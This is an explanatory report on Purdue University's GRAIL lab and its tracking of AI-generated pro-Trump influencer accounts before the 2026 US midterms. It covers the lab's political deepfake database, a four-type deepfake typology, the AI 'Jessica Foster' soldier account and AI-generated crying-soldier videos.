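# Purdue University's tracking of AI-generated political influencers before the 2026 US midterms

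## The lab, the accounts and the terms needed to discuss them

The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University in Indiana was studying political accounts on social media because the US midterm elections were six months away, Utah Public Radio reported on 14 May 2026 in *Here's how AI can misinform voters*. Most of the accounts the lab had identified featured good-looking AI-generated influencers who promoted President Donald Trump and attacked what they called the radical left. Americans voted on 3 November 2026 for every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and Democrats took control of both chambers from Trump's Republicans, as Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. By early December, Democrats had a net gain of nine seats in the Senate and at least 45 in the House.

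An influencer is someone who builds a following online and uses it to promote products or opinions. An AI influencer is a social media account whose public face is an invented, AI-generated person, and whose owner either presents that person as real or does not label the posts as AI-generated. The avatar is the face, body and voice on the screen, and one avatar can appear on several accounts. The news agency AFP gave some examples in a May report, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried as *Fervent and fake* (2026). In a TikTok video, a woman in a red cap with the initials of Trump's slogan, Make America Great Again (MAGA), asks where all her MAGA friends are and offers to follow anyone who comments that they voted for Trump. In an Instagram clip set to the song "YMCA", another avatar announces that she has come out of the closet as a Trump supporter. AFP did not link these examples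 to the lab's set of accounts.

### The lab

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, both assistant professors of political science, founded GRAIL in 2022 and direct it together. Purdue's Department of Political Science hosts GRAIL, which describes itself as a non-profit research centre. In Purdue University's profile of the lab, *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, Daniel Schiff said they started it because most academic think tanks working on AI concentrated on security, international relations or the technology itself, and they wanted to study AI's social, ethical and political effects more broadly. By then the lab had brought together more than 40 faculty members, students and affiliates from six universities, in fields from philosophy and linguistics to criminology and engineering.

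The directors' interests extend beyond elections. According to GRAIL's *People* page, Jackson Schiff studies how new technologies affect government and society, including how citizens and officials communicate online and the technology police use. Daniel Schiff studies how governments and companies set formal and informal rules for AI. Much of the lab's work is unrelated to fake people. One of its larger projects is AGORA, an archive of AI laws and regulations that it runs with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

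Two earlier lines of work are relevant to the accounts. The lab runs the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database (PDID), a coded collection of political fakes that Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. The directors have also studied politicians who dismiss true stories as fabrications. GRAIL therefore approached the avatars with political scientists' questions about voters and public trust. It is not the kind of threat-intelligence firm that companies hire to find out who operates a network of accounts. Its directors' public comments on the avatars deal mostly with what the content looks like, its purpose and what voters should make of it.

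### What is public about the tracking

Public information about the lab's tracking of AI influencers comes from press reports published in April and May 2026. The first was an investigation by Tiffany Hsu of The New York Times, which The Star reprinted as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026). According to the investigation, GRAIL found a dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, while the newspaper separately counted many more on TikTok alone. In May, AFP named the same three platforms and reported "numerous such accounts" without giving a figure. The Utah Public Radio report came a few days later.

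A search of GRAIL's website and the connected Purdue pages turned up no list of the accounts and no report on how the lab found them. In August 2026, GRAIL's *Our Policy Engagement* covered advisory work and commentary on other subjects. Schiff's *Research Outputs*, a datasets page from April, listed six collections, including the PDID, but none of influencer accounts. Purdue University's *Liberal Arts In The News* (2026), a digest of the summer's press mentions, includes the AFP and Utah stories as media coverage and cites no study behind them. The lab may still publish a paper. Its list of academic publications is less useful here because the available version dates from January 2026, before the first press report.

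Without a list of the accounts, nobody else can judge whether the faces are synthetic. The method is also missing, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers searched for political avatars of every kind or started from pro-Trump examples and followed the links outward. The second approach would produce a mostly pro-Trump set whatever else was on the platforms. "Most" is also hard to interpret when the total is unknown. If the lab still had only April's dozen accounts in May, seven would have been enough for a majority. The Utah report is best read as a description of the accounts the lab had come across, not as an estimate of how AI influencers in general divide between the parties.

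### A faked politician and an invented supporter

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to look or sound real. Political deepfakes usually show a real person. For example, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican seeking Democrat Jon Ossoff's Senate seat in Georgia, ran an AI-made video of Ossoff. In it, the fake senator talks about farmers hurt by a government shutdown and adds, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram" (The Express Tribune, 2026).

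Because Ossoff is a real person, a viewer who doubts that clip can check it against his recorded speeches and votes, and reporters can ask his office whether he said it. He also has every reason to object. A well-known politician is likely to deny a damaging fake and is the person best placed to do so.

That check can fail because the person in the clip has a stake in the answer and may lie. The lab's directors and Natália Bueno tested what happens when politicians facing a real scandal falsely claim to be victims of misinformation. Researchers call the benefit of such a claim the liar's dividend. According to Purdue University's *Research on the “Liar’s Dividend” Gains Attention*, the false claim can preserve voters' support, and it works better than apologising or keeping quiet. A politician's denial therefore needs to be checked against recordings and witnesses. Such evidence can exist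 because the clip shows a real person, and the event either happened to that person or did not.

An invented supporter, such as the woman in the red cap, can't be asked whether she voted for Trump and can't complain that a video misquotes her. What such a character says also gives fact-checkers little to check. AFP described a TikTok video of an AI-generated teenage girl on a beach, with text across it reading "Trump is the future of America". That is an opinion millions of real Americans have held. The false part is the suggestion that a real girl holds it. If the same operator runs twenty such accounts, viewers who see several of them will also wrongly think that several people agree. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches the public about AI's capabilities, told the Times that the accounts' makers were trying to "give an illusion of a consensus", according to the Times article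 in The Star.

Some fakes fall in between, using altered photographs of real people. In 2024 unknown operators took photographs of European influencers, among them Debbie Nederlof, altered them with AI and used them for fake profiles on X that promoted Trump. *Deepfake Influencer Photos Fuel Pro-Trump Misinformation Campaign on X* (2024), a summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that CNN and the Centre for Information Resilience found more than 16 of these accounts. Because the faces belonged to real women, an investigator could match a profile picture to its original, and the woman in it could say that she had nothing to do with the account. Neither is possible when the face is fully generated.

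Before the 2024 presidential election, Daniel Schiff showed how easy it is to generate the face of a person who doesn't exist. In WISH-TV's *Purdue profs show how deepfakes could impact 2024 presidential election*, he got a new face with each click of a headshot generator and pointed out that he could use one of the images or a thousand to build profiles for or against a candidate. The generator produced still pictures, while the avatars of 2026 moved and talked.

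*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks to African democracies, describes a synthetic persona as a set of cues that together signal membership of a community: a name, clothes, an accent, religious symbols, regional references and remembered political events. The paper proposes this as a way to think about influence campaigns and does not test whether the cues affect voters. Still, it fits the accounts that reporters described. The cap, the flag on the beach and the claim to come from Texas all signal that the speaker belongs to the viewer's community.

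The distinction also helps separate accounts that might otherwise seem to differ only in which side they support. AFP noted that the pro-Trump influencers competed for attention with anti-Trump AI accounts, such as a Facebook page showing the president in grubby clothes, riding a tricycle down a street full of rubbish. That page puts a real politician in invented scenes rather than inventing a Democrat. Like a cartoon, it can make its point even to people who know it is fake. This is common among political deepfakes. In Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, researchers who had analysed the lab's database wrote that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political ones in circulation. An invented supporter, by contrast, is evidence of support only as long as viewers think she is a real person. *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner's study for the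 network-analysis company Graphika, also separates recurring AI personas from AI deepfakes of public figures, although it found both in the same body of accounts.

### How one post finds its audience

An imaginary post can illustrate the remaining terms. In a video, a woman of about thirty leans against a pickup truck and says that she is Dana, a nurse in Ohio, and that she seems to be the only person on her shift voting Republican. The caption reads: "Tell me I'm not alone! Comment your state and I'll follow you back." An operator wrote the script, and software generated the woman, her voice and the truck.

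The caption is meant to draw engagement, which means views, likes, comments, shares and follows. Platforms use engagement to decide how widely to show a post. Much of what people see on TikTok, Instagram or Facebook comes from a recommendation feed, a stream of posts that the platform's software selects for each user, often from accounts the user has never heard of. The software shows Dana's post to some users and records what they do. If many of them watch to the end or type the name of their state, it shows the post to more people, favouring those whose past behaviour resembles that of the users who responded. The companies do not publish exactly how much weight each factor gets. Dana can still start with no followers, and her operator does not need a list of Republican voters, because the software will find them.

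Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion. A comment saying that Dana is obviously a robot still counts as engagement. Some of the accounts that respond may themselves be bots, or accounts run by software, and the Times article warned that bot activity might have inflated the figures for the avatars it examined. A view count measures how many times a video appeared on a screen. It doesn't show how many people watched the video, believed the speaker or thought differently about an election afterwards.

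Suppose Dana's post carries a disclosure label, a notice that it was made or altered with AI. The operator may have added it, or the platform may have after detecting signs of AI in the file. Viewers would then know that Dana is synthetic, but not who wrote her lines or that the same operator also runs accounts for a synthetic welder in Michigan and a synthetic grandmother in Georgia. The more an operator wants Dana to pass for a real nurse, the less reason they have to label her. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Times that it requires users to disclose photorealistic content made with AI and penalises those who do not, but conceded that such content can be hard to identify. Jackson Schiff told Utah Public Radio that many accounts do not identify their content as synthetic.

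The last term, covert influence operation, means an organised effort to sway politics through accounts that hide who runs them. Dana could be part of one. A foreign intelligence service might have created her to stir up American voters, or a marketing contractor might be running her for a political client who wants to stay hidden. She could equally be the work of someone who sells flags and caps, chose Trump supporters because they comment a lot, and would switch to another subject if it made more money. That seller is also deceiving people, but for money, which makes the operation closer to spam.

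The video and its caption would be the same in every case. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to know where the operator logs in, which accounts share a device and who pays whom. Platforms hold much of this information, but university researchers generally don't have access to it. Viewers know even less, and whoever made the video, they come away believing that a real nurse from Ohio agrees with them when she doesn't exist.

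## Before 2026: the lab's database and its four types of political deepfake

GRAIL began collecting political fakes for the PDID in June 2023, nearly three years before the press reported on the avatars. Christina Walker, a doctoral candidate in political science at Purdue, created the database with the lab's two directors, and the three won an award from a research centre at Northwestern University, according to the university's *Tracking Political Deepfakes*.

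Much of the existing research on deepfakes took place in laboratories and used fakes the researchers had made. Walker and colleagues argued that such studies reveal little about how people behave when they come across a fake online. Engineers had also assembled large sets of deepfakes, mostly to develop detection software. Other researchers kept general lists of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, which had more than 500 entries by 2023. Those lists work best when the harm is easy to identify. The harm from a political fake seldom is, because voters see many messages and counter-messages over a campaign and it is hard to tell which of them changed anyone's mind. The PDID is also a list of incidents, but its coders describe each fake in terms that political scientists use to study propaganda and misinformation.

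### What gets into the database

The lab defines politics broadly. In the founding paper, a political deepfake is one that features or comments on prominent political figures or groups, or on important social issues and events. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more specific test that the lab had adopted by 2025. An image or video qualifies if a politician posted it, if a political figure appears in it, or if it is about a politically connected event such as an election or the response to a natural disaster.

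The database includes "cheapfakes", which people make without AI by cropping, splicing or retouching real material with ordinary editing tools. It also includes pictures and videos that someone has called fake but that may be authentic. These are useful because the lab studies politicians' false claims of fakery. The lab left out audio-only clips at first, partly to keep the work manageable and partly because people tend to believe what they can see. It also excludes highly incendiary sexual or violent content. Most items are in English, and most come from the United States.

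In 2023 the researchers started from news reports about prominent fakes and followed the links in them to other articles and posts. The lab later added a regular search. According to Lin and colleagues, a team of mainly graduate and undergraduate students checks five major social media platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts to catch posts that the platforms might show to only one side. The team still follows the news, and it imports items from other collections, including those of fact-checkers, the magazine WIRED and the digital-forensics researcher Hany Farid. Two people code each item using a shared codebook, and a third steps in if they can't agree.

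These routes all favour fakes that somebody has already noticed. That limits one of the database's original aims, to help show how common political deepfakes are. To measure that, researchers need to take a large set of posts, including genuine ones, and work out what share is synthetic. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) did this for Canada in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* and found that deepfakes made up just under 6% of the images people shared. The PDID has no such set of posts for comparison, so the number of items in it doesn't show what share of the content voters saw was fake.

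### Coding a fake bombing

In 2023 a fabricated picture of a bombing at the Pentagon caused a dip in the US stock market. Walker and colleagues use the picture as an example and note that it is in the database. The table below lists the groups of fields in their paper, with entries a coder might make for the picture. The entries are illustrative, not copied from the lab's record.

| Group of fields | What the coder records | Possible entry for the Pentagon picture |
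|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | Web address, saved file, media format, summary | Still image of a bombing that never happened |
| Social media | Views, likes, comments, shares | The figures shown on the post |
| Source | Name, type and location of whoever made it | Unknown, unless a reporter has traced the maker |
| Sharer | Name, occupation, number of followers | Details of the account that posted it |
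| Target | Name, type, any response | The Pentagon, a government institution, with any official denial |
| Verification | Whether the sharer presented it as real, visible flaws, labels, outside sources | Presented as real; news reports show it was fake |
| Context and content | Text of the post and comments, harm depicted, communication goal | Violence and property damage; goal uncertain |
| Real-world connections | Related events, reported harm | Financial loss |
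| Politics and policy | Policy sector, framing, narrative | Public safety and the military; conflict; no named villain |

Coders record the harm shown in a picture separately from the harm the picture caused. The Pentagon picture shows violence, but reporters linked it to financial damage. Coders must give evidence for any real-world harm they enter, such as a link to a news story.

The communication goal is much harder to code. Coders can choose more than one, including political interference, reputational damage, satire, entertainment and education. The person who made the Pentagon picture may have wanted to move share prices, frighten people or get attention. Coders have to infer the goal from the post, the comments and whatever they can learn about the account. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly subjective. A second coder helps to catch careless entries, but both coders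 can infer the same wrong goal.

Coders classify each fake's framing using five categories from research on news coverage: human interest, conflict, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. They also note the hero, villain, plot and moral of the fake's story. The method would work well on many of the pro-Trump avatars, in whose stories Trump is the hero and the radical left is the villain.

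After the 2024 election, the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reported that most incidents in the lab's data were intended as satire. Damaging someone's reputation was the next most common goal, followed by entertainment. Daniel Schiff described the fakes that criticised candidates or misled people about them as "extensions of traditional U.S. political narratives", with Kamala Harris as a communist or a clown and Trump as a fascist or a criminal. On that evidence, most makers of political fakes in 2024 were repeating familiar attacks with new tools. However, the result depends on how the coders judged intent, and someone accused of spreading a malicious fake has a reason to call it a joke.

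### How large it grew

By October 2025 the PDID contained 939 images and 502 videos, a total of 1,441 items, according to Lin and colleagues. That is an average of about 50 a month since the work began, but the pace must have been uneven, because the lab imported items from other collections and added older ones going back several years.

The total does not reliably show how fast political deepfakes were multiplying. The lab searched more widely in 2025 than in 2023, and the weekly checks and imports would have enlarged the database even if people had made no more fakes than before. Most of the items that Lin and colleagues selected for closer study dated from 2023 and 2024, which they link to the presidential election and the spread of easy AI tools. The lab also began its own collecting in that period, and a fake is easier to find in the week it appears than five years later.

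Lin and colleagues wanted to use those items to test detection software. They excluded anything whose authenticity was too hard to determine, which left 405 images and videos, 360 fake and 45 real. Ten hired labellers first judged each item by eye alone. Specialists in political deepfakes then rechecked the doubtful ones using fact-checking sites, details of who had posted them and their own knowledge of American politics.

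The researchers scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it will rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50%. The best detectors from universities and government programmes reached about 75% on images and 74% on videos. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reached 97% on images and 85% on videos. But users also need a detector to decide whether each item is real or fake, and the general-purpose models had trouble with this. None of the ten that the team tested was right more often than a rule that called everything fake, which would score 89% because 89% of the items were fake. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

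The specialists used context to settle doubtful cases, which would be less useful for an AI influencer. A picture that shows a politician at an event held after the politician's death must be fake. Dana, the imaginary nurse, has no public record for a picture to contradict, so specialists would have to rely more on the footage itself. The detectors generally did worse on video than on still images.

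### Darkfakes, glowfakes, foefakes and fanfakes

The PDID's many fields suit researchers with time to analyse them, but they don't give reporters or lawmakers a quick way to tell one kind of fake from another. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and five co-authors, including Walker and both directors of GRAIL, proposed a simpler scheme in Tech Policy Press in November 2025. It sorts political deepfakes into four types by whether they are realistic and whether they portray their subject positively or negatively. They applied the scheme to a sample from the 2024 presidential election.

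| Type | Realistic? | Portrayal | Example | Share of the 2024 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | A politician in a fabricated affair | 11.6% |
| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | A politician giving a powerful speech that never took place | 10.1% |
| Foefake | No | Negative | An opponent as Darth Vader | 34.8% |
| Fanfake | No | Positive | A candidate as a Marvel superhero | 43.5% |

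In these examples, realism depends more on the scene than on picture quality. Even a flawless video of Trump as a Jedi knight is a fanfake, because nobody will mistake it for news footage. The Collins campaign's video of Jon Ossoff talking about farms is a darkfake, because a senator could have said that. The Facebook page with Trump on a tricycle is full of foefakes.

Politicians use all four types. Wack and the co-authors cite Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York, which released realistic deepfakes, some attacking Zohran Mamdani and some showing Cuomo doing various jobs around the city. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a foefake about Trump's renovation of the White House ballroom, and the White House shared fanfakes of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman.

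The researchers say the 2024 sample had 70 cases, but their percentages match 69: eight darkfakes, seven glowfakes, 24 foefakes and 30 fanfakes. Eight darkfakes out of 70 would be 11.4%. Perhaps one case didn't fit any of the types. The researchers don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the result.

Unrealistic fakes made up 78.3% of the sample. Several fanfakes featured P'Nut, a squirrel with a large Instagram following that animal-control officials had put down. Trump's supporters turned P'Nut into a symbol of government overreach. A voter who saw the squirrel backing Trump could enjoy the picture and feel warmer towards him while knowing it was fake.

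The exact shares deserve less weight. Even if the 69 cases were a random sample of the campaign's political deepfakes, the true share of darkfakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. The cases also came from a database of fakes that people had noticed, which could include obvious ones, such as a picture of a candidate as Darth Vader, but would miss any darkfake good enough to fool everybody. Journalists and fact-checkers look hardest for fakes that deceive, which biases the sample in the other direction, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

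The shares also don't measure how many people saw each type. A single darkfake shown to ten million voters could matter more than 30 fanfakes that circulated among existing supporters. The researchers also found that newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce darkfakes, and they suggest that generative AI may be less useful for deception than people had thought. That evidence is weak because it rests on only eight darkfakes, and it dates from before the talking avatars of 2026.

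The distinction between positive and negative portrayals is still useful for interpreting another study of the same election. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement Around the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) assembled 231 deepfakes, partly from the PDID. Trump featured in 111 of them and Harris in 79. If fanfakes were as common in that collection as in the lab's sample, many of the Trump items were tributes, so the paper's description of both politicians as "targeted" could wrongly suggest that Trump was the main victim.

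### Where an invented supporter fits

The beach video that AFP described would probably qualify for the PDID because its slogan is about Trump, and commenting on a prominent political figure is enough under the founding definition. Dana's video mentions no politician, but she talks about voting Republican, so a coder could include it as a video about an election.

Dana is harder to place among the four types. Her video is realistic and favours a party, so it seems closest to a glowfake, which Wack and the co-authors describe as a realistic attempt to glorify a candidate or party. But their examples of glowfakes all show a politician doing something that did not happen, such as Cuomo at work or a candidate giving a speech. Dana's video shows a fake supporter and no politician.

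The other half of the scheme, which depends on how a fake portrays its subject, is also hard to apply. If the subject is Dana, the portrayal is positive, since the operator has made her friendly and good-looking, but she has no reputation to improve. If the subject is Trump or the Republican Party, the type can change from one post to the next. A video in which Dana praises Trump resembles a glowfake, while one in which she attacks the radical left has the realism and hostility of a darkfake, although she impersonates no opponent and invents no scandal. A researcher who classified the videos separately would put Dana in two categories and could miss that both videos showed the same character.

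P'Nut the squirrel is in some ways more like Dana, the invented nurse, than any faked politician is. Both are invented endorsements meant to make Trump's side look appealing. But everyone understands that the squirrel is a joke, while Dana has to pass for a real nurse.

The typology still describes fakes about politicians well, which is what it was designed to do. The longer version also covers intention, disclosure and dissemination, which are more informative about an avatar than whether the portrayal is favorable. For Dana, a researcher would want to know whether the operator discloses that she is synthetic and how many other accounts are spreading the same message.

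The remedy also depends on the type, and Wack and the co-authors recommend detection software and quick debunking for darkfakes, and teaching people about propaganda techniques for glowfakes. Neither approach fully suits Dana. A lesson about flattering pictures of politicians won't help viewers who see no politician, and detection software would help only if it worked reliably on video.

### Counting posts and counting accounts

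Coders can fill in most of the PDID's fields for Dana's video. They can save the file, copy the view count and record that she presents herself as real. But they are also supposed to give the sharer's name and occupation, and the ones shown on screen, Dana and nurse, are fictional. An AI influencer's account is part of the fake, so coders can't describe the two separately as they could in the Pentagon case.

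This affects what a researcher should count. Suppose Dana's operator makes 40 videos and posts each one on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. There are then 120 posts, 40 videos, three accounts, one avatar and one operator, and a headline could correctly use any of these numbers. If the operator gives the same face a second name and three more accounts, the number of accounts doubles, but there is still one avatar and one operator.

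When the same deepfake turned up on several platforms, Postiglione and colleagues recorded it once, listed the places where they had found it and took the engagement figures from a platform where it was still available. That makes sense for studying deepfakes, because a popular one would otherwise be counted several times. Someone studying a network would want to keep each copy as a separate record, with the time and the account, because three accounts that post the same video within a minute of one another may well have the same operator.

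Deletion causes different problems for the two kinds of record. Postiglione and colleagues excluded 59 of the 414 items they first gathered because those items were no longer online. The PDID is better protected, since the lab planned to keep a downloaded file of each fake. But a saved file preserves only one video, not the rest of Dana's page, such as her older posts, her previous usernames or a link to a shop selling flags. All of that can disappear at once when a platform removes an account. The removal date is also worth recording, because if ten accounts disappear on the same afternoon, the platform may have found a connection between them, or a single operator may have decided to quit.

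Investigators most need to know how accounts are connected, but the published overview of the PDID lists no field for this. Coders note who shared a fake and how many followers that account had. To track AI influencers, they would also need to record which accounts use the same face, script or shop, and check each account regularly for changes. If a pro-Trump avatar started selling diet pills after the election, for example, an investigator would learn something about its operator that they couldn't learn from any single political post.

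The dozen accounts that GRAIL had found by April 2026 can't be added to the 1,441 items in the database or compared with them, because a single account could have posted three videos or several hundred.

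## November 2025 to March 2026: an AI-generated soldier gains a million followers

Between late November 2025 and mid-March 2026, an unknown operator posted more than 50 photos and videos of "Jessica Foster", an AI-generated blonde American soldier, on one Instagram account. The account gained about a million followers and had no label disclosing that she was AI-generated.

### The posts

The first video appeared on Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026). Foster sat beneath an American flag in a tight shirt, and the caption asked straight men who liked an "American army girl" to respond. The Daily Beast also dates the first posts to November and reports that the comments filled with the red hearts the caption had requested. However,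 *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of is an AI* (Diaz, 2026) says the profile went live on 14 December. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) notes both dates and uses November. The November date has better support because the Post describes the first video as well as dating it.

The operator soon began placing Foster in scenes based on the news. In one picture she held Nicolás Maduro, the captured former president of Venezuela. In others she took part in an invasion of Greenland, accepted roses from Trump in the Oval Office on Valentine's Day, and walked across a tarmac with him on the day the United States began bombing Iran. She posed with Vladimir Putin and with Volodymyr Zelensky, and the operator wrote a caption telling Zelensky to wear a suit next time. The footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared too. Between these scenes, the operator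 posted pillow fights with other female soldiers and many pictures of her bare feet.

Sam Gregory, director of the deepfake research group Witness, told the Post that image generators had become better at keeping a character's face consistent across pictures and at placing the character beside real people. An operator could therefore make an invented woman appear to have a career. Gregory thought Foster's closeness to power set her apart from the many other beautiful women online, real and fake.

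### The audience

Reports disagree about whether the account passed a million followers. Diaz, writing on 11 March, and the Post both say it did. The Spanish broadcaster Telecinco, in a report listed by the AI Incident Database, said "almost a million". Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* and The Asia Business Daily's *MAGA Woman Next to Trump in Uniform Who Captivated a Million Men* give similar figures. Telecinco may have checked the account earlier. The other two relied on coverage by Diaz or the Post, so their lower figures are probably loose rounding rather than separate counts. The account has since gone, but the best estimate is just over a million followers by mid-March.

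Who the followers were is less clear. The line in Diaz's article that a fake soldier "duped a million patriots" goes beyond the evidence. Many followers may have had no vote in the United States. The pictures with Messi had set off heavy coverage in Spain and Latin America, Diaz then came across Foster in the Spanish sports press, and one of Foster's regular admirers was a Brazilian transport official. The posts drew more than 100,000 comments, and while many commenters praised Foster's looks or cheered her on, others knew she was AI and said so. Nobody surveyed the followers, so the share who believed she was real is unknown. Some may not have cared, which would fit Daniel Schiff's remark, quoted in Briefly's *'They feel true': political deepfakes are growing in influence*, that to many people such images "feel true".

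Before anyone published a count of pro-Trump avatars, the Foster account showed that an invented partisan could draw a very large audience within months, using a single account and a modest number of posts. Its operator combined Trump with sex appeal, football stars and a war, so no one can tell how much the politics contributed to its popularity.

### What the account was selling

The Instagram profile linked to a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography. Subscribing was free, but the operator made money from tips and pictures of feet. Diaz reported that tips on a single post could exceed $100. The Daily Beast, citing the same reporting, gave a higher figure of hundreds of dollars a post. No one has published the total earnings.

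OnlyFans requires every account to belong to a verified adult. When Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigates online deception, asked the company about Foster, a spokesperson said the account belonged to a creator with verified identification. Silverman then subscribed. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) report in *Briefing* that the paid pictures appeared to show a real woman with her face hidden, which would mean the account used a synthetic face to sell pictures of a real woman's body.

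OnlyFans later told the Post that it had removed the account for breaking its rule on verified humans. The two statements are difficult to reconcile. The site also requires AI-generated content to resemble the account holder and carry a tag. A verified woman could have broken that rule, but OnlyFans didn't cite it. The operator moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI models and labels them "generated or enhanced". Customers could find a disclosure on the paid page that was missing from Instagram, where the operator had recruited them.

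Other operators used the same method with less politics or none. Silverman and Mantzarlis described a group of ten accounts, including Foster's, with nearly three million followers in total. Two of the avatars were policewomen who posed with Trump but also with Will Ferrell and Leonardo DiCaprio. In an earlier investigation, Indicator, the publication the two journalists run, had found an avatar whose pictures with the wrestler John Cena received over 3.2 million likes. She too was part of a group that mostly sent followers to Fanvue. These operators used famous faces to get attention, and Trump's could work as well as a wrestler's, so Foster's support for him may have been only advertising.

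### How reporters established that she was fake

Viewers spotted errors in Foster's uniform before the American press did. Military veterans and members of Free Republic, a conservative forum, noticed that the name tape on her combat uniform read "JESSICA", though the Army uses a soldier's last name. Users of a military forum on Reddit pointed out an Air Force logo where a rank badge should be, Net Influencer reported.

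Reporters found more inconsistencies. The insignia on her uniforms variously suggested a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger school and a one-star general, according to the Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The American flag behind her in the first video was wrong. She spoke at a "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. The Daily Beast noticed that she claimed to be at the Super Bowl, but the background showed the Kansas City Chiefs, who had missed the playoffs, as one of the teams. It also counted at least six meetings with Trump in under three months, far more than an ordinary soldier would be expected to have. Yet, as Diaz observed, no major American news outlet had ever covered her.

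The Post then asked the Army, and a spokeswoman said officials could find no records of Foster.

The missing record shows that the Army had no soldier under that name, but a real woman in a costume could have used a false name and sewn on the wrong badges. A malformed flag or a Super Bowl with the wrong team suggests that a picture was fabricated, though someone could have pasted a real woman into it. The combination of fabricated scenes, visible glitches and, as Gregory told the Post, no history of her anywhere else suggests that she was wholly invented. The Post therefore wrote that an AI image generator had "probably" created her.

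Foster was also unusually easy to check. Her operator placed her in the military, which keeps personnel records, and next to some of the most photographed people in the world. Dana, the imaginary nurse from Ohio, would be harder to check because she names no hospital and meets nobody famous. The details that made Foster worth following also gave reporters most of their evidence, so an operator who wanted an avatar to last would leave them out.

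### The removal

The operator did not reply to the Post's request for comment, but then posted a new picture of Foster aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz on 18 March. Instagram removed the account the next day, according to La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026). Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed* reported that Meta confirmed the account had violated its policies, but neither article identifies which ones.

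It is also unclear whose questions prompted the removal. Silverman had sent Meta his list of accounts about a week before, and all but one were still online on 13 March. Indicator has since reported that Meta took down 14 accounts of undisclosed AI influencers who posed with celebrities. Foster's account fits that description, though Indicator doesn't name it. The account had run for almost four months, and Meta removed it only after journalists had written to the company.

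In November, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that an X account in the name of "Anna Blackwell" appeared to be reusing some pictures from the original account, which was gone by then. *Fact Check* compared Blackwell's uniform with the Army's guide, which calls for a knee-length skirt and low brown pumps. Her skirt was well above the knee, and her shoes were black with high heels.

### Crying soldiers and the Iran war

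Within two weeks of the start of the war with Iran on 28 February, AI-generated clips of troops weeping beside rubble or coffins were reaching the families of deployed service members, according to Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord*. Foster was one character with a continuing story, but many of the new accounts showed a different soldier in each video, so viewers could not get to know any of them.

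One such clip spread widely on X in early April, where one post received 4.4 million views. The post presented a sentimental video as an anti-war one, claiming the soldier said she did not want the war. In the clip itself, she said she missed her family but was "still here, serving my country" (Tuquero, 2026, *Does this video show a US soldier crying*).

PolitiFact, which published that check, followed it on 16 April with a broader study. In *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, Tuquero (2026) identified at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated service members. Together they had more than 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views. Another version of the article with the same date gives 24.9 million views for the same number of accounts. The higher figure is about 170 views per follower, probably in large part because of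 recommendation feeds.

The soldiers asked for engagement while grieving. One, standing in snow, asked her parents whether she had earned their follow and "thumbs up" yet. Another said in a 12 April video that it was almost Christmas. Some clips were labelled as AI-generated, but commenters still seemed to think they were real.

The table sets out the main signs from PolitiFact's two articles, with the reasons a viewer shouldn't rely on any one of them.

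| Sign | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Different people repeat one script | Soldiers on the same account deliver nearly identical messages | Real people also copy popular scripts |
| New account that posts constantly | Accounts that began around the start of the war | Real people also join when a war begins |
| Garbled lettering | A name tape in gibberish; "U.S." with three full stops | A better generator or a second attempt can fix it |
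| Misplaced insignia | A rank patch at the side of the chest instead of the middle | A person in a costume can make the same mistake |
| Details that change during a clip | Stars on a flag patch change shape; moles vanish and return | Viewers have to look closely, often at single frames |
| Traces of the software | A watermark from Veo, Google's video generator; clips of about eight seconds | Operators can crop the mark and join clips together |

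The first two signs concern the account, so an operator can't remove them by generating a cleaner picture. GRAIL's Daniel Schiff pointed to the same kind of evidence in an email interview with PolitiFact on 14 April, saying that many of the accounts were "relatively new and engage in fairly uniform patterns of influence-style posting". PolitiFact found the 11 accounts itself, and its article doesn't connect them to the dozen that GRAIL identified that spring.

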